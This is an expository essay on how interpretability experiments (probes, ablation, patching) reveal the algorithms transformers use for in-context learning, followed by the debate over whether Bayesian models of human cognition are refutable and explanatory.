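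## What do a network's internal computations show about how it reaches its predictions?

If two procedures give the same output for every input, only evidence from inside the network can show which one it uses. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a transformer, whereas nobody can measure a brain this completely. But these numbers are hard to interpret because they aren't labeled with what they represent.

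### What counts as evidence for an algorithm?

Each algorithm produces particular intermediate results. On the earlier prompt with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), gradient descent passes through the estimates 0.8, 1.12 and 1.248 on its way to 1.333. The example-by-example update passes through an estimate of 1 and keeps a running precision, which rises from 1 to 2 and then 6. A network that uses the example-by-example update should therefore hold a precision somewhere in its activations, while one that uses gradient descent doesn't need to.

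To look for such a quantity, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that tries to predict the quantity from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain the information, but that doesn't show that the network uses it. A flexible probe may do the calculation itself, since even the first layer's activations contain the examples, which are enough in principle to compute least squares. The network may also carry information that doesn't affect its predictions.

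Researchers intervene on a network to test whether it uses a particular component or piece of information to make its predictions. In *ablation*, they remove a component, or replace its output with an average, and measure how much worse the predictions get. In *patching*, they copy activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and see whether the answer changes as their theory implies. Patching is usually more informative because it can show what a component does, not just that the network needs it. Similarly, unplugging a cash register shows only that it needs electricity, but changing a stored price from $3 to $5 and seeing the total rise by $2 shows what the stored number is for.

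Researchers can also derive from a theory what the attention weights and value vectors should be, and compare them with those of a trained network. The network calculates its output from these quantities, so there is little doubt that it uses them.

### Gradient descent or something faster?

Besides comparing outputs with textbook methods, Akyürek and colleagues probed transformers trained on four-dimensional regression for the sum Σ x_i y_i and the least-squares coefficients. The sum became easy to decode around layer 7 and the coefficients around layer 12, the order in which one would compute them. Probes did poorly on the input layer, so they were not computing these quantities entirely from the raw inputs. The probes also recovered the sum much less well from a network trained with one fixed coefficient vector, which did not need to infer the coefficients from the prompt.

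These controls make the decoding more convincing, but the decoded quantities are consistent with several algorithms. For example, the first gradient step from zero is proportional to Σ x_i y_i, and the exact least-squares formula uses the same sum. The probes also worked better with a hidden layer, so the network encodes both quantities nonlinearly, unlike the constructions in the paper's proofs. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

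Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared algorithms by how fast they improve. They trained a 12-layer transformer on noise-free linear regression with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. To see what the network could predict at each layer, they fitted a new output layer to that layer's activations, keeping all the other weights fixed. They compared these predictions with successive steps of gradient descent and of iterative Newton's method, which refines an estimate of the inverse matrix that least squares requires.

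With one coefficient, the matrix is just the number S = Σ x_i², and Newton's method estimates 1/S by repeating

M_new = 2M − S × M²

For the prompt above, S is 5 and Σ x_i y_i is 8, so the least-squares answer is 8/5 = 1.6. If M starts at 0.1, Newton's method gives estimates of w of 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.594. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 gives 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 in its first four steps, and reaches 1.594 at its eighth. In this example, k iterations of Newton's method give the same estimate as 2^k gradient steps.

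In the trained transformer, each layer from the third to the ninth advanced the predictions by about three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer's predictions grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers were equivalent to hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues also tried inputs whose variance was 100 times larger in half the directions than in the rest. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 iterations.

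This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. BFGS, another fast method, corresponded just as steadily with the layers, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates "some second-order method", one that uses the curvature of the loss. They prove that a transformer can run Newton's method at one iteration per layer, with eight extra layers for setup and readout. The trained network gained about three iterations per layer, so it can't be following that construction step by step. Fu and colleagues also note that a variant of gradient descent, discovered later, can mimic Newton's method and reach similar speeds. And a refitted output layer is itself a probe, so it shows how good a prediction is available at each depth but not how the next layer improves it.

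All these methods converge on least squares, which is the Bayesian answer for noise-free data with this prior. They therefore differ only at the algorithmic level, and the levels view easily reconciles them.

### Do pretrained language models use gradient descent?

The regression networks were trained only on regression prompts. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) asked whether the findings carry over to a model pretrained on ordinary text. They mainly studied LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights.

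In a model of LLaMA's size, von Oswald and colleagues' construction for gradient descent would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key weight matrices to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero, which rules out the construction as written. This is weaker evidence against gradient descent in general, because the same calculation in a rotated coordinate system would need hardly any zeros.

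Shen and colleagues' second argument is that the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not batch gradient descent, which adds up the gradients of all the examples. When they put eight examples from AG News, a dataset of news topics, into ten different orders, LLaMA's output probabilities changed considerably, and by more than when they retrained the model on the examples with variants of gradient descent that do depend on order. In-context learning in LLaMA is therefore not exactly equivalent to batch gradient descent. The result is equally hard to reconcile with a Bayesian predictor that treats the examples as interchangeable, since multiplying the same likelihoods in a different order gives the same posterior.

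Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning with those after retraining on the same examples. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Retraining also used examples much less efficiently, reaching 42% accuracy on AG News with eight examples and needing 512 to reach 69%.

These comparisons count most directly against Dai and colleagues' idea that in-context learning works like retraining the model. The learned-algorithm account usually claims instead that the network trains a small model held in its activations. To imitate this, Shen and colleagues retrained only the value matrix of a single layer and again found a mismatch, but they could not search everywhere such a model might be. They conclude that the equivalence with gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

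### Belief states in the activations

Other researchers have looked inside networks for Bayesian quantities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on text from hidden Markov models. The ideal predictor for such text tracks a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The hidden state corresponds to the task in in-context learning, except that it can change from one token to the next.

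A belief state can contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. If an observer starts at an unknown point and sees 0, 1, the random bit must come next, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it is certain to be 0. After 1, 0, the next token is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 0.75. The two contexts therefore give the same next-token prediction but different belief states.

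The main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the belief states that Mess3 can produce form a fractal. Using linear regression, Shai and colleagues found a plane in the 64-dimensional activation space in which the points formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and checked it on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input, so the regression was not simply forcing the activations into the desired shape.

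A harder test used a process with 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers found the belief states only when they combined the activations of all layers, which makes sense if the last layer discards distinctions that no longer affect the output.

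A good predictor has to distinguish contexts that call for different predictions, so some trace of the belief state should be decodable. That requirement alone doesn't explain the simple linear arrangement or the extra information about later tokens. But Shai and colleagues decoded the belief states without changing them, and their results don't show how the network computes them.

### One correction per token

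Two of that study's researchers, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, later returned to Mess3 with other colleagues in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025). They worked out how a single-layer transformer computes belief states, and their account comes closest to joining the computational and algorithmic levels.

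Exact belief updating is recursive. When a token z arrives, the new belief in hidden state j is

new belief in j = Σ_i (old belief in i) × p(z, j | i) / p(z)

where p(z, j | i) is the probability that the process emits z and moves to j when it is in i, and p(z) is the probability of z under the old beliefs. Each update needs the result of the one before. An attention layer handles all positions at once, and at each position it can only add up contributions from the tokens so far. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore asked what belief updating would look like if each token had to contribute separately. Their answer starts from the probability of a state before any token has appeared and adds one correction per token:

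p(state) + Σ_s [p(state | token s) − p(state)]

Suppose there are two equally likely hidden states, the state never changes, and each of two tokens favours the first state by 0.8 to 0.2. The exact posterior for the first state is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941. Adding the change each token would make on its own to the prior gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is too large to be a probability, so a later part of the network has to correct it. The correction is easy in this example because the sum still reflects how much the evidence favours one state. A third such token raises the sum to 1.4 and the exact posterior to 0.985, and a feed-forward network could learn to turn 1.1 into 0.941 and 1.4 into 0.985.

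In Mess3 the hidden state changes over time, so older tokens should count for less. The process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and each step multiplies any departure from equal beliefs by 1 − 3x. Piotrowski and colleagues trained one network with x = 0.15, which makes this factor 0.55, and with each state emitting its most likely token with probability α = 0.6. Starting from equal beliefs, a token raises the probability of its corresponding state from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. That correction falls to 0.147 after one step and 0.081 after two. After a long run of one token, adding the corrections to 0.333 gives a total near 0.93, while the exact belief is near 0.82.

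The trained attention weights followed this decay closely and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The value vectors formed three clusters, one per token, which pointed towards the corners of the triangle of beliefs. Because softmax shares must sum to one, the first token gets an unusually large share of attention at the second position. The theory predicts that its value vector should be shorter to compensate, and it was. After attention, the activations formed the fractal that the sum predicts, which looks quite different from the fractal of exact beliefs. After the feed-forward network, they closely matched the exact beliefs.

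The best test came from processes that change state often, where x is above 1/3 and the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5 the process always leaves its current state, so a token from one step ago is evidence against the state it indicates, a token from two steps ago is evidence for it, and the sign keeps alternating with distance. A single attention head can't alternate signs because its attention weights are never negative. The theory implies that the network needs two heads with opposite value vectors, one for even distances and one for odd. Networks with two heads learned this split, while networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse.

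The token embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the predicted one, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't yet understand why. The match was closest for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range. The decay in attention is a weaker test than the need for a second head, because they noticed the decay before they derived its exact form. They also describe what the feed-forward network achieves but not how.

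Within these limits, the explanation uses both levels. The Bayesian ideal determines what each token's correction should be, and the architecture explains why the network adds the corrections up. Neither alone would have been enough to predict the intermediate fractal or the second head.

### Small transformers with known posteriors

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) studied deeper networks, with six to nine layers and about 2.7 million weights. In one task, each sequence reveals a new one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols, one pair at a time. After 17 pairs, three outputs are unused, and the posterior predictive gives each a probability of 1/3. In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states. The model's probabilities are encoded at the start of the sequence.

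They mainly compared uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits. With three equally likely outputs, for instance, the exact value is 1.58 bits. The transformers' entropy was off by an average of 0.003 bits for the mappings and 0.000075 bits for the hidden Markov models. A prediction can have the right entropy and still favour the wrong symbols, so they also compared the full distributions, which agreed closely. On hidden Markov sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training, the entropy error rose to 0.029 bits.

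Ablation showed that these predictions depend on the whole network. Removing any one layer from the mapping network raised its error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. A version trained on the hidden Markov task with no attention in its top two layers did fairly well at the training length, with an error of 0.0016 bits, but its error was 1.79 bits at 2.5 times that length.

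Agarwal and colleagues infer a mechanism with three stages. The first layer sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers eliminate hypotheses that conflict with the evidence, and the late layers make the probabilities more precise. Attention becomes more concentrated on the remaining candidates in deeper layers, as this account implies. But the ablations show only that each layer matters, which would also be true of many other mechanisms. A network could also solve the mapping task without tracking the probabilities of all the possible mappings. It can simply rule out the outputs it has seen and divide the probability equally among the rest.

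Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of architectures is useful for the levels view because it shows that two networks can approximate the same posterior predictive by different means. Mamba, a selective state-space model with no attention, tracked the hidden Markov models with an average error of 0.024 bits, against 0.049 for the transformer in that comparison. Mamba's final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. Agarwal and colleagues say that their Bayesian claim is about the input-output function.

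### Changing what the network has inferred

Patching provides the most direct evidence that a network uses an inferred task. Gibson and colleagues applied it to their two-layer transformers, which either identify the Markov chain behind a sequence or estimate its transition probabilities from scratch. To find the relevant connections, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

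The networks that estimate probabilities from scratch use an *induction head*, a circuit that spans both layers. The first layer's attention copies the previous state into each position. The second layer's attention selects the positions where that copy matches the current state and averages the states at those positions. In the sequence A B A C A B A, for example, the three earlier A's were followed by B, C and B, so the circuit gives B a probability of 2/3.

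The networks that identify a chain work differently. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second layer's attention averages these codes over the whole sequence to form a *task vector*. The last feed-forward network combines this vector with the current state to make a prediction. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence into a run on another chain's sequence, the network switched to the first chain's transition probabilities. During training, the information in the vector about which chain produced the sequence grew towards the maximum of 6 bits for 64 chains. A linear probe also indicated that the vector represents the posterior over chains rather than the raw frequencies of pairs.

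Averaging is a sensible way to build such a posterior. Apart from a term for the first state, the log-probability of a sequence under a given chain is a sum of one term for each pair of neighbouring states. The average of those terms contains everything needed to compare the chains except the number of pairs. However, the patching experiment doesn't show that the network treats the vector as a set of probabilities in every respect. A stricter test would insert a vector that represents uncertainty between two chains and check that the network's prediction is the average of the two chains' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

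Raj and Reddy used patching to test whether later layers depend on the results of earlier ones. In their regression task, the possible coefficient vectors are the 256 endpoints of a tree with eight levels of forks. Each fork has its own coordinate, and the sign of the coefficient at that coordinate shows which branch to take. In the network they patched, each of eight layers could extract only one number from the examples, so a good strategy is to check the first fork, then the fork it leads to, and so on.

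The researchers recorded the keys, which determine what each layer extracts, during a run on a prompt from one endpoint, then inserted them into a run on a prompt from another. This caused large errors when the two paths separated near the start of the tree and the insertion began at an early layer. It had little effect when the endpoints were close together or the insertion began at a late layer. What a layer extracts therefore depends on what the network has already inferred. The deep networks did better than the best single-layer strategy the researchers could find, but worse than a step-by-step strategy they had designed by hand, so the networks' inference was not optimal.

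### Is Bayesian inference also an algorithm?

These experiments make the levels view's division between the two accounts less tidy, because some of the machinery appears to be Bayesian too.

Marr's algorithmic level includes both representations and steps, and a network can be Bayesian in one but not the other. The Mess3 transformers represent probabilities for the hidden state internally, so these probabilities are not just part of the researcher's description of the outputs. But the transformers don't compute them by applying Bayes' rule to one token at a time. They add separate corrections and then adjust the total, so it would be misleading to say that they run Bayes' rule.

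Researchers could mistake other quantities for Bayesian representations. In the example with two unchanging states, the number of tokens favouring each state determines the posterior, so a flexible probe could decode a probability from a network that stores only a count. Calling the stored quantity a probability is informative if the network encodes the probability in a simple form and later layers use it as one, for instance to weight the predictions of different tasks. Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether Bayesian models describe real mental quantities or only summarise behaviour. Experiments can help answer the corresponding question for small networks.

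Gibson and colleagues matched both of their main circuits to a Bayesian predictor, but the circuits work differently. In the networks that identify a chain, there is evidence that the activations encode a posterior over chains, and replacing the vector that carries it changes the prediction accordingly. The induction head matches its predictor by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which doesn't require representing possible chains or their probabilities. The Bayesian account therefore describes only what the induction head computes. For the networks that identify a chain, it is also a claim about how they compute it, so it competes directly with other accounts of the mechanism.

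## Can a Bayesian model of the human mind be proved wrong?

The experiment with the bars showed that a researcher who is free to choose the prior can make a poor rule look optimal. Especially since 2011, cognitive scientists have argued about how often Bayesian models of people rely on this freedom and whether any result could count against them.

### Guessing the length of a poem

One well-known Bayesian model concerns how people guess everyday quantities. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to imagine that a friend had quoted line 5 of a poem, and to guess the poem's length. They asked similar questions about lifespans, film takings and the reigns of pharaohs.

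The model treats each possible length T as a hypothesis, and the prior for T is the share of poems with that length. If the friend is equally likely to quote any line, the chance of hearing line 5 is 1/T for a poem of at least five lines and zero for a shorter one. The posterior is therefore

p(T | line 5) is proportional to p(T) × 1/T

Suppose that 40% of poems have 14 lines and the other 60% have 50. If a friend quotes line 5 of a poem, the probability that it has 14 lines rises to 0.70. The model's answer is the median of the posterior, which is 14. If the friend quotes line 20 instead, the answer has to be 50.

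For questions where records existed, Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the prior from those records, so they could not adjust it to fit people's answers. On most of these questions, the median answer was close to the model's. They concluded that everyday judgements "follow the same optimal statistical principles as perception and memory".

Two questions needed other priors. People overestimated how long pharaohs reigned, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another group for the length of a typical reign. That group's estimate was also too high, and a prior based on it fitted the original guesses. There were no records of how long people spend on hold on the telephone, so the researchers worked backwards from people's answers to a prior that would produce them. Agreement with the model is much weaker evidence in that case, because the answers helped determine the prior.

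### Can a suitable prior explain any answer?

Jones and Love (2011) argued in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* that Bayesian models of cognition are badly underconstrained. In their view, researchers seldom measure the environments their models describe and seldom compare several Bayesian models of the same task. They drew parallels with behaviourism and evolutionary psychology, and objected that the models leave out mechanism.

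A coin shows how much freedom an unmeasured prior allows. Suppose that a person sees 7 heads in 10 tosses and then estimates the probability of heads on the next toss. Modellers often describe beliefs about a coin's bias with a Beta(a, b) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After h heads in n tosses, the Bayesian prediction is

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

so a and b work like heads and tails that the person has already counted. With a uniform prior, which is Beta(1, 1), the prediction is the 8/12 from the earlier coin example. Other priors give very different predictions from the same tosses:

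| Prior | Prediction after 7 heads in 10 tosses |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.667 |
| Beta(1000, 1000) | 0.501 |
| Beta(83, 7) | 0.900 |
| Beta(13, 77) | 0.200 |

A person who answers 0.5 may be ignoring the tosses, or may be nearly certain that the coin is fair. Someone who answers 0.9 may be exaggerating the evidence, or may expect coins to land heads about 92% of the time. For any answer strictly between 0 and 1, some Beta prior makes it correct.

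A commentary in the same issue as Jones and Love's article sketched a proof that any behaviour is rational for some Bayesian agent. For example, when the prior and the likelihood are both free, a model can make it rational to take an umbrella when the sky is clear and leave it at home when the sky is cloudy. This is sensible for someone who believes that clear and cloudy mornings are equally common, and that rain follows 90% of clear mornings but only 10% of cloudy ones. These beliefs imply a prior probability of 0.5 for rain and, by Bayes' rule, a likelihood of 0.9 for a clear sky on a day when it will rain.

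The same method works for other behaviour. For each piece of evidence, the modeller assigns most of the probability to a state of the world in which the person's action is the best one. These probabilities, together with any assumption about how often each piece of evidence occurs, determine a prior and a likelihood. If an action isn't the best one in any state of the world, the modeller can change the utilities, which measure how good or bad each outcome is for the person.

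The claim that someone is rational given *some* beliefs and goals therefore rules out nothing. But a model can still be proved wrong if its assumptions are set independently of the behavior it explains. Weather records would quickly refute the claim that the umbrella carrier's beliefs match the local climate, and an interview might refute the claim that the person holds those beliefs.

Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that Jones and Love had attacked a position nobody holds. They said that Bayesian researchers pay close attention to the structure of the environment and to behavioural data, and rigorously compare models both within and across papers. The poem question supports their claim about the environment, since its prior came from actual poems. One such study shows that Bayesian models can be constrained, but it does not answer Jones and Love's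 complaint that most of them are not.

### Just-so stories

*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) supports that complaint with cases from several fields. The title alludes to Rudyard Kipling's children's stories, which invent explanations for things like the leopard's spots. Bowers and Davis accept that Bayes' rule is the right way to calculate probabilities, but they object that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utilities until almost any behaviour looks nearly optimal. If the data had come out differently, they argue, a different Bayesian model would have supported the same conclusion.

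In the invented example of the poem, changing the likelihood or the utilities changes the answer even if the prior stays at 40% and 60%. The original likelihood assumes that the friend first picks a poem and then a line from it. If the friend instead picks from all the lines in all the poems, a poem's chance of supplying the quotation is proportional to its length. This cancels the factor of 1/T, so the longer poem keeps its probability of 0.6 and the median answer changes from 14 to 50. The median is the best answer when the loss in utility is proportional to the size of the error. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the best answer is the mean, which is about 25 under the original likelihood.

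Research on speed perception shows how such adjustments can arise. People tend to see a faint moving pattern as slower than a clear one moving at the same speed. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, in *Motion Illusions as Optimal Percepts* (2002), explained this with a prior that favours slow speeds, since a prior has more influence when the evidence is poor. Thompson, Brooks and Hammett later found that at high speeds a faint pattern can look faster than a clear one, which is the opposite of what this prior implies. A modeller could restore the fit with a prior that rises again at high speeds. Revising a model in this way is fine, but the new prior needs support besides the result that prompted it, such as measurements of the speeds people encounter.

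Bowers and Davis also say that researchers rarely test Bayesian models against theories in which people are merely good at a task. Many psychologists think evolution produces solutions that are good enough, or better than the available alternatives, without being optimal. These theories and Bayesian ones often make similar predictions, so a close fit to the Bayesian answer may not favour either.

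The guesses about everyday quantities became a test of this point. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei proposed in 2008 that each person remembers only a few examples and answers with the smallest one that is large enough. Someone who remembers one 14-line poem and one 50-line poem will answer 14 after line 5 and 50 after line 20, just as the Bayesian model does. When averaged over many people with different memories, the rule's answers fitted the original data about as well as the Bayesian model's.

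Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish then tested the two theories against each other in *The Wisdom of Individuals* (2009), using each answer to generate the next question. If a person guessed that a film would take $80 million in total, for instance, the next question might be about a film that had so far taken a random amount below $80 million. If people answer by sampling from a Bayesian posterior, a long series of their answers will reproduce their prior, but if they remember only a few examples, their answers should keep returning to a few values. The Bayesian prediction could have proved wrong, but the results instead contradicted the theory of a few remembered examples and suggested that individuals know a good deal about how these quantities vary.

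Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that Bowers and Davis misunderstood the motivation for Bayesian models and did not evaluate the approach against specific alternatives. They distinguish the Bayesian framework from the models built with it. Experiments can refute an individual model, such as one of how people guess the length of a poem, but the framework is a way of constructing models, and researchers judge it by how useful those models are. They also say that an optimal solution supports a teleological explanation, which explains behaviour by the purpose it serves.

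This distinction is reasonable, since a failed model of poems would not show that a model of lifespans is wrong. But Bowers and Davis (2012) responded that, in practice, researchers treat a model's success as evidence that people are nearly optimal. Their example was the Bayesian Reader, a model of word recognition by Dennis Norris, one of Griffiths's co-authors on the reply. They said it is not always clear that the teleological explanation amounts to more than the claim that people perform nearly optimally. If successful models support a general claim of optimality, then failed models must also count against it. Griffiths and colleagues can avoid this by treating the framework only as a set of tools, but then its successes don't show that the mind as a whole is close to optimal.

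### Choosing the tasks and the models

The published record can mislead even when every published model fits well. In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) identified two ways this can happen. (This is Ernest Davis, not Bowers's coauthor Colin Davis.) In *task selection*, researchers report the tasks on which people look optimal and pay less attention to similar tasks on which they do not. In *model selection*, the fit depends on choices about the prior or the decision rule that could easily have been different.

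To show the first problem, Marcus and Davis took a model of people's intuitions about physics and applied it unchanged to the closely related task of predicting which way a balance beam will tip. People often get this wrong when the heavier weight is nearer the pivot. A model in which people simulate physics fairly accurately has to account for these errors as well as for correct judgments.

To show the second, Marcus and Davis recalculated the predictions for the poem question and others. They emphasise in their supplement that all their alternatives are probabilistic models with the same structure as the originals. They changed details such as the data behind the prior, using sources they considered more accurate or more relevant. A prior taken from records therefore still depends on someone's choice of which records are relevant. For example, a friend's favourite line probably comes from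 a poem that people like to read aloud, and such poems may be shorter than those in a large archive.

Marcus and Davis also examined a model of communication by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman. Suppose that a speaker can use one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and says "blue". The listener may reason that someone who meant the blue circle would probably have said "circle", which fits only one object. In the model, the speaker chooses among the true words with probabilities inversely proportional to the number of objects each fits. A speaker who means the circle therefore says "blue" a third of the time, and one who means the blue square says it half the time. If both objects were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the blue square is

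(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

If the speaker instead always chooses the most specific word, they would never say "blue" to mean the circle, so the probability that they meant the blue square is 1. Both rules are reasonable, and both models are Bayesian.

Goodman and colleagues replied in *Relevant and Robust* (2015) that the choices behind their models were well motivated and that the approach does not require people to be optimal at everything. This is a good answer to the charge of model selection when the same rule works in many experiments, because each new experiment could have contradicted it, but it is less convincing when the rule varies between studies. The charge of task selection is harder to answer with examples of success, since those examples may be an unrepresentative sample. A better answer would be to choose a range of tasks before seeing how people do on them and report every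 result.

### What must a refutable model fix?

Some experiments leave no room to choose a prior because the question supplies it. Bowers and Davis describe a man from a population in which 0.5% have lung cancer. He tests positive on a blood test that detects 99.5% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 1% of people without cancer. The probability that he has cancer is

(0.005 × 0.995) / (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.995 × 0.01) = 0.33

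Doctors tend to get such problems wrong. In one study that Bowers and Davis cite, only 22% of general practitioners could work out the low probability of disease after a positive result. In another, 95 out of 100 doctors gave roughly the test's detection rate, which in this problem would mean answering 99.5% instead of 33%. That answer would be correct if two thirds of such men had cancer, but the rate given in the problem is much lower. These results refute the claim that doctors apply Bayes' rule correctly to the numbers in such problems, though the same doctors might do better with frequencies they have learned from experience.

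When a prior cannot be measured, a researcher can still assume that it stays the same from one question to the next. Suppose someone estimates a coin's chance of heads as 0.9 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and a similar coin's as 0.7 after 70 heads in 100. Many Beta priors fit either answer, but none fits both. A modeller could switch to a different kind of prior, in which 99% of coins have a 0.95 chance of heads and the rest have a 0.7 chance. This prior gives 0.90 for the first question and 0.70 for the second. But it cannot give an estimate below 0.7, so the model fails if the same person says 0.5 after 3 heads in 10. Each further question makes it harder to find a prior that fits all the answers by accident.

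The likelihood also limits what a Bayesian model can predict. If it describes independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, seeing a head can never lower the probability of another head, whatever the prior. Let θ be the coin's probability of heads and E the average over the person's current beliefs. The person's probability of heads is E[θ], and after one more head it becomes E[θ²]/E[θ]. This is at least as large as E[θ] because the variance of θ, E[θ²] − E[θ]², cannot be negative. People who commit the gambler's fallacy, thinking tails becomes more likely after a run of heads, therefore contradict every model of this kind.

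A modeller could reply that these people think of tosses as cards dealt from a shuffled pack. With five red and five black cards, the chance of another red after three reds is only 2/7. But this model also implies that after five reds the next card must be black, so someone who still gives red a reasonable chance at that point is not using it.

To be refutable, a Bayesian model has to specify which possibilities people consider, how they think the evidence arises, and how they turn a posterior into an answer. It also has to specify where the prior comes from, or at least which questions share a prior. The modeller needs to settle all of this before seeing the answers used to test the model, because otherwise they can use the data that contradict one version to choose the next.

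### Giving up the claim of optimality

In *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (2017), Tauber, Navarro and colleagues distinguished two uses of Bayesian models that researchers often confuse. A normative model sets a standard, and people who match it count as optimal. A descriptive model is a psychological theory of what people believe and how they revise their beliefs, without implying that the beliefs are correct or the revisions ideal. In a descriptive model, researchers may estimate the prior from people's answers, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did with the telephone question.

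The main reason for calling Bayesian models of the mind just-so stories no longer applies when a good fit isn't taken as evidence that people are optimal. If someone puts the chance of heads at 0.9 after seeing 7 heads in 10 flips, the researcher can infer that the person expects coins to favour heads, without having to find an environment in which that expectation would be sensible.

Estimating the prior makes a model more flexible, so fitting the answers used for the estimate is a weak test. Tauber and colleagues therefore recommend the methods that statisticians use to compare models of different complexity. In the coin example, a researcher could estimate a and b from half of a person's answers and use them to predict the other half. If a simpler rule, such as repeating the observed share of heads, predicts those answers better, the result counts against the Bayesian theory even though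 its prior was free to vary.

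## Do Bayesian models of the human mind explain behaviour or only describe it?

Suppose a researcher fits a Bayesian model to half of a person's judgements about coins, and it predicts the other half better than any simpler rule. We still wouldn't know how the person gets from seeing the tosses to giving an answer. They might count heads, recall a few similar coins, or weigh up many possible biases the coin could have. Critics therefore say that such a model only describes behaviour. In their view, showing that the behaviour is optimal doesn't explain it, because that still leaves open what produces it.

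### The comparison with behaviourism

Behaviourists studied how behaviour depends on stimuli and rewards, and the strictest of them refused to discuss mental processes. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love see a similar refusal in research that tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone. The modeller works out what evidence people receive and the best response to it, but not how people arrive at their responses. The comparison is imperfect because Bayesian models use hypotheses and priors, which a behaviourist would have rejected. It is strongest for researchers who use these terms only as mathematical tools and don't claim that anything in the mind corresponds to them.

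Jones and Love oppose what they call "Bayesian Fundamentalism", the view that rational analysis can explain human behaviour without any evidence about mental representations, limited resources, the brain or child development. "Enlightened" Bayesians treat the parts of a model as claims about the mind. For instance, if a model of word learning contains a list of candidate meanings, they would ask whether learners consider those meanings and how many they can keep in mind at once.

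Appealing to the computational level can also protect a theory from awkward evidence. Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, lists what a theorist gives up by looking only at the environment: physiology, brain imaging, reaction times, much of cognitive development, and research on heuristics and biases. Some of this evidence, such as reaction times, doesn't bear on what people compute, since two people can give the same estimate, one in half a second and the other in five. But biases affect the answers themselves. If people judge a coin differently after heads-tails-tails than after tails-tails-heads, then a model that treats the tosses as interchangeable is wrong about the input-output function. Its defenders can instead say that it describes only the ideal, but then they need another account of what people do.

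It is hard to find anyone who defends Fundamentalism. Chater and colleagues denied that it exists, and Zednik and Jäkel agree that Bayesian researchers rarely reject the lower levels outright. These researchers more often say that a rational analysis makes no commitment about mechanisms. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) accepts that Bayesian research should take account of mental processes, but calls the division into two camps a false dichotomy, because the Enlightened work depends on the more abstract kind. Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, goes further, proposing that Bayesian inference is one of the mechanisms by which children learn causal models of the world. The charge that Bayesian models only describe behaviour clearly doesn't apply to her proposal, whatever the evidence for it, so we need to know what a given model claims before we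 can tell whether the charge is fair.

### An instrument or a description of the mind?

Many of these arguments concern how people combine their senses. Suppose that you judge the width of a block by sight and by touch. Sight suggests 10 cm, with an error variance of 1, and touch suggests 13 cm, with an error variance of 2. The best estimate weights each sense by its reliability (one divided by the variance), which gives

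(2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × 13 = 11 cm

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks found that people combine sight and touch in nearly this optimal way.

Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argued in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012) that we should read such models as instruments for predicting and summarising behaviour. On this view, a model's success doesn't commit us to any claim about how neurons produce the behaviour. The best argument for instrumentalism is that very different procedures give the same answers. As Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian pointed out in 2009, anyone who adds the two cues with the right weights will match the Bayesian observer, however they came by the weights. A large enough lookup table would also match it.

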